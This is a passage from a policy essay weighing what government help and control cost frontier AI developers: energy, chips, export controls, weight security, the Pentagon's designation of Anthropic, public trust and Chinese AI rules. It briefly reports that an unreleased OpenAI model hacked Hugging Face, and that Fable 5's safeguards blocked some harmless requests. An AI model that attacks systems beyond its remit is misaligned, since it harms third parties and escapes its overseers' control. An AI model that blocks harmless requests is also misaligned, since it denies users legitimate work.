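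Some American companies are trying to avoid the queue by building their own gas plants. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* calculates that a reliable supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs. Gas turbines are also scarce, after orders jumped by 70% in 2025. The agency expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also identifies transformers and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, as bottlenecks.

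The agency's latest projection, reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), is nevertheless that data centres will use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity by 2030, up from 485 in 2025. But government cash in this market would mostly raise the price of turbines and memory. A government could do more with permits and grid connections, which companies can't buy from anyone else. If a faster permit let a developer open a data centre six months early, and the new chips added 26% to its research compute, the extra compute would offset a 10% slowdown for those six months.

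### What governments have given, and for what price

Governments have rarely asked for ownership in return for this kind of help. The table gives examples from AI, and from other industries where AI has no good example yet.

| Help | Who received it | How much | What the US government asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal land | Offered to data centre builders at four Energy Department sites, 2025 | Leases, no cash | Rent, with the builders paying for construction |
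| Priority orders | Pfizer, 2021 | First call on pumps and filters for its vaccine | Vaccine doses at an agreed price |
| Loan | The power company Constellation, 2025 | $1 billion to restart a nuclear reactor | Repayment with interest |
| Grant | The chipmaker TSMC, 2024 | $6.6 billion | Factories in Arizona and limits on expansion in China |
| Purchases | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, 2025 | Up to $200 million each | AI for the Pentagon |
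| Purchases with a guaranteed price | The rare-earth miner MP Materials, 2025 | $400 million for shares, and a minimum price for ten years | About 15% of the company |

Building on federal land saves little money, since land is a small part of the cost of a data centre. It can save time, because some federal sites already have power lines and decades of environmental records. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. He also revoked an order by President Biden that had asked companies using federal land to bring enough clean electricity for their needs. The conditions attached to federal help can therefore change with the president.

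Under the Defense Production Act, the government can mark a contract as a priority, and the supplier has to fill it before its other orders. The supplier can pass the priority on to its own suppliers. No frontier developer is publicly known to have received such a priority for chips or transformers. A priority order could move a developer from the back of a three-year queue for transformers to the front, but other buyers would wait longer because the factory would still make the same number. In 2021 the head of India's largest vaccine maker complained that American priority orders were keeping bags and filters from his company.

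The Act is also weakest where AI developers need help most. South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, TSMC does most of the advanced packaging in Taiwan, and the president can't give orders to factories in either country. The Act also lets the government lend money and guarantee purchases so that companies expand production. This increases supply eventually, but transformers, which President Biden declared essential under the Act in 2022, were still on the IEA's list of bottlenecks four years later.

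Microsoft benefits from the Constellation loan because it has agreed to buy the reactor's electricity for 20 years, but it gave the government no shares and accepted no new rules about its models. OpenAI's finance chief suggested in November 2025 that the government could guarantee loans for AI chips, but she withdrew the idea within a day, and the White House's AI adviser ruled out a bailout. A guarantee that lowered the interest rate by two percentage points on $100 billion of debt would save a developer $2 billion a year. It would also give the developer something close to the soft budget constraint that Kornai described, because lenders would worry less about whether the data centres made money.

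Government purchases can decide whether a small company succeeds. In December 2008, when SpaceX was almost out of money, NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract for cargo flights, and Elon Musk kept control. Frontier developers are now too large to depend on help of this size. Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract was worth about what the company earned in a day in the third quarter of 2026. The dispute over "any lawful purpose" nevertheless began with that contract, so a customer that provides little of a developer's revenue can still cause it a lot of trouble.

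### Public supercomputers against private spending

According to the IEA, the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, much of it in data centres, and will invest about 75% more in 2026, or roughly $700 billion. The agency expects investors to spend about $4 trillion on data centres by 2030. Bank of America forecasts $1 trillion for 2026 and $2.1 trillion for 2028, according to EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028*. The two forecasts differ widely, probably because they count different things, but public programmes are tiny compared with either.

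Britain's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI, cost £225 million, and the government plans to spend up to £2 billion on public AI compute by 2030. The European Union has announced a €20 billion fund to help pay for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The whole fund, if spent in a single year, would equal about 3% of what the technology companies are spending in 2026.

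These machines look more useful judged by Kaplan's figure than judged by money. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips about as fast as an H100, so it would need about 17 months for 10²⁶ operations, and the model would be out of date before it was finished. But the US Energy Department has announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 newer Nvidia chips. If each is twice as fast as an H100, Solstice could do the same run in about two weeks. A European gigafactory could also do this.

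So a government could train a model on the scale of most Claude models with a computer it already plans to have. It would have much more trouble running the thousands of experiments researchers use to decide what to train. Scientists in fields such as climate and medicine also have a claim on public supercomputers, and they would object if one AI project took one over for months. In October 2025, Anthropic arranged to use up to a million of Google's AI chips, ten times as many as Solstice will have.

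### Whether a state could keep paying

A rich state could afford one frontier developer. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute, which is more than NASA's budget but less than 0.6% of US federal spending. A state that owned one developer wouldn't need to match the entire industry's $700 billion, which would take a tenth of federal spending.

Keeping up with growing demand for compute is harder. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. American agencies start planning a budget about 18 months before the money arrives. An agency whose needs grew at Anthropic's rate would have to ask Congress for eight times its present needs, and that request would prove too large if growth slowed.

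Growth in computing power will probably slow, because the supply of turbines and memory doesn't quadruple every year. The IEA expects electricity use by AI data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow about 25% a year. A government budget could keep up with that pace much more easily than with annual quadrupling.

Congress can also commit money for several years, as it did in 2022 with $39 billion in grants for chip factories, but it can change its mind. In 1993 it cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion on it, because the estimated cost had more than doubled. Opponents of an AI project could make the same argument every year if its costs quadrupled, even if the increases were planned.

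Private funding can stop suddenly. The IEA warns that data centres now cost more than companies can pay from their own funds, so construction depends on investors' confidence. If the stock market fell sharply, a developer backed by a state willing to wait for returns might keep building while its private rivals cancelled orders. This is the best financial argument for state backing, but it applies only in a crash. So far, developers have raised private money much faster than any legislature could have approved it.

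### Slowing rivals with chip export controls

A government can also protect a developer's lead by slowing its rivals. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. By Tadepalli's formula, a rival that loses half its research compute slows by 27%. An American developer slowed 10% by regulation would still gain about two months a year on that rival, unless the rival could make up the loss by copying.

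Export controls on chips don't speed up American developers, except that they may free some scarce memory and packaging for chips sold to American customers. Anthropic benefits equally from the controls whether the government owns it, regulates it or leaves it alone, while Nvidia loses sales.

There is good evidence that the chip controls hurt Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but was the ban on advanced chips. In November 2026, 东方财富网 ran a headline about tight supplies of computing power and limits at DeepSeek. But by Raschka's measure, Chinese developers are closer to the frontier now than in early 2025. Without the controls, the gap might have closed faster, or Chinese companies might have put less effort into efficient methods and their own chips.

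Smuggling weakens the controls. The Center for a New American Security (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert servers to China. The alleged scheme involved $2.5 billion in sales.

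If 140,000 smuggled chips were all as fast as an H100 and in one place, they could do 10²⁶ operations in three weeks. They are scattered among many buyers, but the total explains why backslashN worries that limits on compute may no longer keep dangerous models out of reach. Export controls can't reliably stop a Chinese developer from training one strong model, but they can slow it down by making it ration compute among experiments and customers.

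The US government has not applied its export controls consistently. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, which is far better than those China could legally buy before, in return for 25% of the revenue. An American developer might accept strict rules at home because it expects export controls to hold back its rivals, but it could lose that protection suddenly.

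### Protecting model weights

The risk of theft was Aschenbrenner's main argument for state control. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Sella Nevo and colleagues, 2024), from the research institute RAND, defines five levels of security. The highest is meant to stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states, and the report concludes that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it limited how fast data can leave its systems, so that a thief would need longer to copy a large model. It did not claim that its measures would stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

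The value of protecting a model from theft depends on how far ahead its developer is. If a rival steals the newest model of a developer with a four-month lead, the developer loses at most those four months, unless the rival steals the next model too. Protection that slows the developer by 10% sets it back 1.2 months every year, so on speed alone it is worthwhile only if it cuts the yearly chance of a successful theft by at least 30 percentage points. Better security against criminals or terrorists could still justify the slowdown.

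Theft would do more damage if the developer had much stronger unreleased models, or if AI research came to depend mostly on having the best model. It does less damage now than Aschenbrenner expected, because a Chinese developer about three months behind can save only about that much time by stealing.

The state's own security record is mixed. Hackers obtained some of the National Security Agency's (NSA) secret tools and published them in 2017, and other attackers used one to disable hospital computers in Britain. Still, the agency sees attacks that no company can see. It already gives free cybersecurity services to companies with Pentagon contracts, so a developer can get some protection by becoming a supplier. Classified warnings are harder to share because they require a clearance to read, but a few cleared security staff could handle them while the researchers work as before.

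### Help without control

State help offsets the disadvantages of government control only if the developer couldn't get that help without accepting control. Most of what the US government has offered is available without it. Companies can lease federal land, borrow for power plants and sell to the Pentagon while their managers stay in charge, and every American developer benefits from chip export controls. Help that all American developers receive may help the country stay ahead of China, but it can't offset the disadvantage of a developer that the government controls more tightly than its American rivals.

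Priority orders are the most likely exception. The law allows them only for national defence, which it defines broadly, so a developer would probably have to take on defence work to get one. The strongest protection against spies may also require the government to inspect a company's systems and vet some of its staff. Both involve more regulation without requiring government ownership.

The US government may be starting to ask for more in return for its money. TSMC received its grant in 2024 without giving up any shares, but the government took shares in Intel and MP Materials in 2025 and has since agreed on stakes in nine quantum computing companies. An AI developer that asked the government for $10 billion in 2027 might have to offer shares too, though a passive minority stake would probably slow it very little.

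Government control can also reduce a developer's compute. Anthropic has not published how much compute it promised the government after the June 2026 order. If it promised 5% of its research compute, Tadepalli's formula implies a slowdown of about 2.3%, which would erase a four-month lead in a little over 14 years.

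## Public trust, customers and access to markets

Supporters of oversight argue that it can win customers for a developer as well as restrain it. Government checks might reassure buyers, make it clearer what a company can be sued for, prevent an accident that would lead to harsher rules, and persuade people to accept data centres near their homes. Whether this works depends partly on what buyers need to trust:

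- The product. Does the model do its job without causing harm?
- The company. Will the developer keep its promises about privacy, price and permitted uses?
- The government behind the company. Will it leave the service running and keep out of customers' data?

A bank in Seoul could accept an American safety review as evidence that a model is safe, but the review would not assure the bank that the US government will never switch the model off.

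### What the public says it wants

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. Our World in Data reports that 73% of respondents to a September Quinnipiac poll were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A year earlier, 80% told Gallup they wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development.

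These answers show that regulation is popular, but not that a regulated developer would sell more. A 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 66% of people used AI regularly and only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least one person in five used it regularly without being willing to trust it. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous, so a safety certificate may help a developer more in Germany than in Indonesia.

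### Whether buyers pay for certified safety

Other markets provide better evidence than AI does. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that revenue rose by almost 6% at restaurants with an A and fell slightly at those with a C. They also found fewer cases of food poisoning, but Daniel Ho and colleagues later attributed that drop to the end of a salmonella outbreak. The grades seem to have affected where people ate, whether or not they made the food safer.

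Voluntary certificates can be less reliable than mandatory inspections. Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without one. The county inspected every restaurant, but websites chose whether to apply for the seal, and dishonest ones had the most to gain from it. The US government's voluntary review of AI models partly avoids this problem because all the leading developers participate. But its criteria were still secret in October, so customers couldn't know what passing meant.

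Some buyers only do business with certified companies. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it the Top Secret facility clearance it needed to work on classified projects. In June 2025 the company also received the highest level of cloud security approval for unclassified government work, and its Pentagon contract followed in July. These approvals helped it compete.

Ordinary businesses seem less interested. Fable 5 returned from its suspension with safeguards the government accepted, but customers mostly complained about the price. The case is an imperfect test because the safeguards also blocked some harmless requests, which made the product worse.

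### Lawsuits and accidents

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. The company says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

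Federal approval might not have protected OpenAI from these lawsuits. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that the Food and Drug Administration's full approval of a medical device blocks most state-law claims about the device's safety. A year later it let a patient sue a drug company over a warning label the agency had approved. The rulings differed because of what Congress had written about state law for each kind of product. None of the three main AI bills now in Congress would override stronger state laws, so a developer with federal approval could probably still face similar suits. As far as outsiders can tell, the government's reviews have also concentrated on hacking, so they might not have caught the harms alleged in the complaints.

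Preventing an accident could be worth a great deal to a developer. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after investing more than $10 billion. Waymo, which had permits from the same regulators, kept them and expanded. Cruise's permits did not prevent the accident, but because regulators could treat the two companies differently, Waymo may have avoided being punished for Cruise's mistake.

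Frontier developers may be less fortunate, because the main bills in Congress would cover all of them. Ryan Fedasiuk of AEI recounts in an interview with James Pethokoukis's newsletter *Faster, Please!* that an unreleased OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. Pre-release review could easily have come too late, since OpenAI was still working on the model. Evaluators inside the company would have had a better chance of preventing the attack.

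### Consent for data centres

Local opposition limits how fast developers can get computing power. In August 2026, Faster, Please! listed a report by the news site Heatmap that 75% of Americans oppose new data centres in their area. Lawsuits were challenging local building bans as unconstitutional, and voters were trying to remove officials who had supported data centres.

Pethokoukis compares this with the public's rejection of nuclear power. He mostly blames the AI companies, whose leaders spent years predicting mass unemployment and disaster. He expects the opposition to delay construction and make it more expensive, but not to stop it as long as investors still expect high returns. Oversight may not bring public consent, since nuclear power was among the most closely regulated industries in the country and lost public support anyway.

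Neighbours of data centres complain about electricity bills, water and noise. Safety tests of models won't help with those complaints, but utility regulation might. In July 2025 Ohio's regulators decided that new data centres served by one of the state's big utilities must pay for at least 85% of the electricity they reserve, even if they use less. A year later, a memo warned that an Ohio senator could lose his seat over ties to data centres. The rule evidently hadn't ended the opposition, though it covers only part of the state and most voters have probably never heard of it.

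### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026 a political dispute closed the American defence market to Anthropic, even though the military liked its product. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its limits on how the military could use the model. The company dropped most of them but kept its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and existing law was too weak to prevent abuses of AI surveillance.

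On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The court pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since invoking the Act would imply that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation would imply that it was a danger.

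Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that the Pentagon accepted limits similar to Anthropic's, but Amodei reportedly told his staff that OpenAI's arrangement was "safety theater".

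On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo justified the designation, emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here". Hegseth's formal letter reached Anthropic later that day. The military then had 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws with different definitions of a supply chain risk.

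| | 2010 procurement law | 2018 supply chain law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Manipulate a product so that it stops working as needed |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful by 2–1, 25 September |

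Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures on 26 March and struck down most of them in August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, without first giving the company a chance to respond. The Pentagon had also backed away from its main security concern, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after the military had installed it. The ruling lets the Pentagon choose another supplier, but not punish Anthropic outside the disputed contract (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

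The Washington court refused to suspend the other designation in April and upheld it in September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), two of the three judges held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. They said that Anthropic could shape each new version of Claude through training, and that the military could not keep using old versions "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered only deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

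In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defends the Pentagon, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. That is a good reason for the military to buy from another supplier, but a poor one for stopping the housing finance agency from using Claude or forbidding a contractor from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

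Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

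### What the designation cost

Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50–100%, and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

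Even so, Anthropic grew quickly. Its annualised revenue passed $19 billion in early March, up from about $14 billion a few weeks before, according to The Decoder, and had passed $30 billion by the time Quartz published *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued*. An estimate quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic's popularity surges amid Pentagon rift* (2026) put defence contracts at perhaps 5% of its business. At the early March rate, that would be a little under $1 billion a year, and the company was adding about that much annualised revenue each week.

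The growth came largely from Anthropic's coding tool, so it doesn't show that the designation was harmless. Hegseth had originally announced a ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic, which was far more dangerous to the company than losing defence sales. Anthropic depends on Amazon and Google for computing power, and both sell to the military, so the ban could have cut off the company's access to chips as well as customers. Amodei argued in March that the formal designation covered only Claude's use in Pentagon contracts, and Judge Lin blocked the wider ban before the government enforced it.

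Many consumers sided with Anthropic. More than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the first week of March, according to Fortune (2026), and it became the top AI app in Apple's store in over 20 countries. Many ChatGPT users uninstalled the app after OpenAI's Pentagon deal. These customers seem to have trusted Anthropic more because it had resisted the government, which a state-owned developer could hardly have done. But sign-ups at that rate add up to about seven million people in a week, and ChatGPT already had more than 800 million weekly users.

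Investors have to consider the risk of another such dispute. Anthropic's share prospectus warns that government actions and attitudes could cost it revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

### Foreign buyers and American control

The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave foreign customers a reason to distrust the government behind an American model. Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had gained access to Mythos to find security flaws. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) describes some of the reaction abroad. The founder of the Korean start-up Upstage said his country should become as self-reliant in AI as it can. Paul Triolo, a consultant, expected governments and companies to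 look at models from Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and the better Chinese developers. Another analyst expected Middle Eastern countries to build their own models.

Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% in a day, and the company advertised its new open-weight model by saying that nobody could suddenly withdraw it. Customers who have downloaded such a model can keep running it whatever the US or Chinese government decides, but either government could block the next version.

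Much of this interest predates the order. South Korea already had a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models, and Chinese models were popular in developing countries because they were cheap. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, against $50 for Fable 5.

Foreign buyers have threatened to leave American technology companies before. After Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance in 2013, the think tank ITIF estimated that US cloud companies could lose $22–35 billion over three years. But European cloud companies' share of the European market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, according to Synergy Research Group, as Amazon, Microsoft and Google kept growing. A shutdown is harder to ignore than surveillance because it stops the customer's work. In 2025 the International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source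 product, after American sanctions on its prosecutor raised fears that the court could lose access to Microsoft's software.

Chinese developers have a similar problem. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 over its handling of personal data, and Australia banned it from government devices a few days later. Both countries still allow companies to run DeepSeek's open-weight models on their own servers, so a developer can win back some foreign customers by giving up control of its model. An American developer that released the weights of its best models would lose the revenue it earns by keeping them closed.

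Some disappointed customers may switch to another developer in the same country. Japan responded to the June order by suggesting that it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence, which would take business from Anthropic but keep it in the United States. If Washington restricted several developers in the same way, Japan would have to look outside the United States. The Cairo Review therefore recommends oversight that is predictable enough to keep foreign users' confidence.

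### Regulation as protection for large developers

Regulation could strengthen a leading developer at home by burdening its smaller competitors more. Suppose a licence costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate, but 4% for a company with annual revenue of $500 million. Data protection law and drug approval both hurt small firms more than large ones.

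Fedasiuk predicts that frontier developers will keep emphasising catastrophic risks to justify careful, centralised development, while their competitors play the risks down. But he considers the risks real, so a developer's warning can be true even if it benefits the developer.

Large companies have not consistently acted as if regulation protected them. Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a strict California safety bill in 2024. By August 2026 OpenAI was calling for stronger AI laws in California. It may have begun to see an advantage in them, or its model's attack on Hugging Face may have changed the politics.

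Economists disagree about whether regulation generally keeps new companies out. Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok found in 2018 that American industries with more federal regulation had not seen a larger decline in start-ups. Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon found in 2019 that regulation did hurt small firms, especially in industries that spend heavily on lobbying. The details of a law probably matter more than the number of rules. New York's AI law has a revenue threshold, so it costs a new developer almost nothing until the developer is fairly large. A secret review framework that only the big companies have read is much more likely to protect those companies from competition.

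Compliance isn't the main obstacle for a new frontier developer. Anthropic spends about 2,000 times as much on compute each year as the hypothetical $20 million licence would cost, and a company that can raise money on that scale can also afford the licence.

If rules did drive competitors out, the remaining developers would face less competition at home, but the country might fall behind. If each company had an independent 20% chance of finding the next big improvement within a year, the chance that at least one would find it would be 67% with five companies and 49% with three. Customers would also have fewer American alternatives if the government again shut one off.

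## Whether rivals are free of constraints

Every frontier developer answers to at least one government, so the premise that constraints slow rivals less is a claim about degree. An American developer competes with other American companies, Chinese companies, and people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

### Competitors at home

American developers are subject to the same statutes, but case-by-case government decisions can affect them unequally. A law like California's SB 53 covers all the leading companies, so it can do little to change their ranking. In 2026, however, the June export order and the Pentagon's designation applied only to Anthropic. OpenAI had to release GPT-5.6 in stages, while no comparable order against Google became public.

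An order restricting one company favours its rivals only until the government restricts them too. Gordon pointed out in June that the government could apply the same export controls to OpenAI or Google, so a customer who left Anthropic for either would still face that risk.

### Lightly regulated countries

South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026 with a maximum fine of 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Japan's 2025 law has no penalties. Neither country has a frontier developer, so light regulation evidently isn't enough to produce one. The foreign rivals that worry US officials are in China, where the state interferes much more.

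### Registration and content rules in China

China's early AI rules covered recommendation algorithms in 2021, synthetic images and audio in 2022, and generative AI in 2023. Carnegie Endowment (2023) identifies control of information as a central goal of all three. The first draft of the generative AI rule required a model's output to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. The final version calls for companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempts research and any product not offered to the Chinese public.

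A company must test a public chatbot and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launching it. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second, so a company can't pass by making the model refuse every political question.

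Registration in China was slow at first. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August. In 2024 an employee of a Hangzhou company told the Financial Times that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that the process took months. But by the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 services. Research is exempt, so registration's only effect is to delay releases in the Chinese market.

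The content rules don't seem to have made the models much less capable either. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on subjects that China censors, and the model's scores in mathematics and reasoning hardly changed. So adding the refusals probably hadn't made R1 much less capable, though DeepSeek's staff may have spent a lot of time on them.

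Newer rules have done more visible harm. In July 2026 China began to regulate services that imitate a human personality for lasting emotional interaction. China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen switched off their custom agents rather than adapt them in time. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and users protested because they lost their chat histories. According to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, some platforms suspended their role-play features pending further review, so those features may return. The companies lost a popular product, but companion characters have little effect on which company builds the most capable model.

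Chinese companies also have to keep up with many separate rules from different agencies, a problem similar to the patchwork of state laws that American companies complain about. In April 2026 ten agencies issued measures on ethics reviews of AI research. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) describes them as part of a system in which institutions mainly review themselves. A single AI law has been on the legislature's work plan for two years, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that nobody has published an official draft.

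### State money, and the chips that come with it

The Chinese state also helps its private AI developers. According to the Cairo Review, it builds large computing platforms, leases out compute, buys AI services and gets state-owned firms to work with developers. In January 2025 state-backed investors set up an AI fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion.

That is small compared with private American spending. According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), AI spending in 2025 came to $350 billion or more at the four biggest American technology firms and to under $40 billion at comparable Chinese ones. Even if the fund had spent all its money in one year, it would have closed less than 3% of the gap.

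State money also comes with conditions. In November 2025 Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. If a developer with only Nvidia chips replaced half of them, one for one, with Huawei's, its compute would fall by 37.5%, which by Tadepalli's formula would slow its research by about 19%. A developer that got enough extra Huawei chips for free could still benefit, but production of these chips is limited.

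### Travel limits and the sale of Manus

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they would reveal secrets or that the Americans would detain them. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Neither report describes a published rule, and nobody has measured the harm. Researchers who can't travel miss conferences and find it harder to recruit colleagues abroad. But foreign companies can't easily hire them away, so the restrictions may help their employers at the researchers' expense.

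The case of Manus, which makes AI agents, was a clearer warning to founders. The magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) reports that Manus moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December Meta agreed to buy it for $2–2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks, and in April 2026 the government prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

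The government thus kept Meta from getting the technology. But Chinese founders now know they may not be able to sell to an American company even after moving abroad, and investors may pay less for a company with fewer possible buyers. No American developer has had to unwind a sale like this.

### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that the draft would ban some exports altogether, including agents for defence systems and models trained on sensitive national data.

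Other models become restricted, according to 荣, if they meet any one of three conditions:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train the model.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

DeepSeek-V3 used about a thirtieth of that compute, so the first condition alone would probably have missed many good Chinese models. The third condition can't miss the best ones, because its threshold rises as the leading models improve. A company may therefore come under export control simply by doing well. But DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the restrictions as more clearly defined than before, which should make planning easier.

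Technology that is already public is exempt, and this exempts most of the leading Chinese models.

| Model | Condition it meets | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | More than 2 trillion parameters | Exempt, because the weights are public |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max | More than 2 trillion parameters | Open version exempt |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | In the top ten, with 1.6 trillion parameters | Exempt, because the weights are public |
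| Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | More than 2 trillion parameters | Restricted, because the weights are not public |

The exemption is less useful for the next model, which isn't public until the company publishes it. The commerce ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, but companies already have to register certain transfers while they wait for the final rules. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced on 22 October, six days after registration began, that DeepSeek and the Shanghai company MiniMax had registered. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. So far the interim rule has not stopped Chinese companies from releasing strong models.

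The draft is also milder than Washington's June order, which cut foreigners off from Fable 5 altogether. Under the draft, foreign customers could still use a restricted Chinese model online.

Beijing has discussed going further. In July officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. They also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence, according to Cheung and Wang. At a court roundtable in May, the law professor Chen Bing had proposed three tiers: basic open models would need a simple filing, frontier models would face security assessments and export controls, and the most sensitive models would in principle not be published. Trivium China, a consultancy, says Beijing is weighing security risks against the competitiveness of its models. If Beijing puts security first, Chinese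 developers could lose the foreign users that free downloads have brought them.

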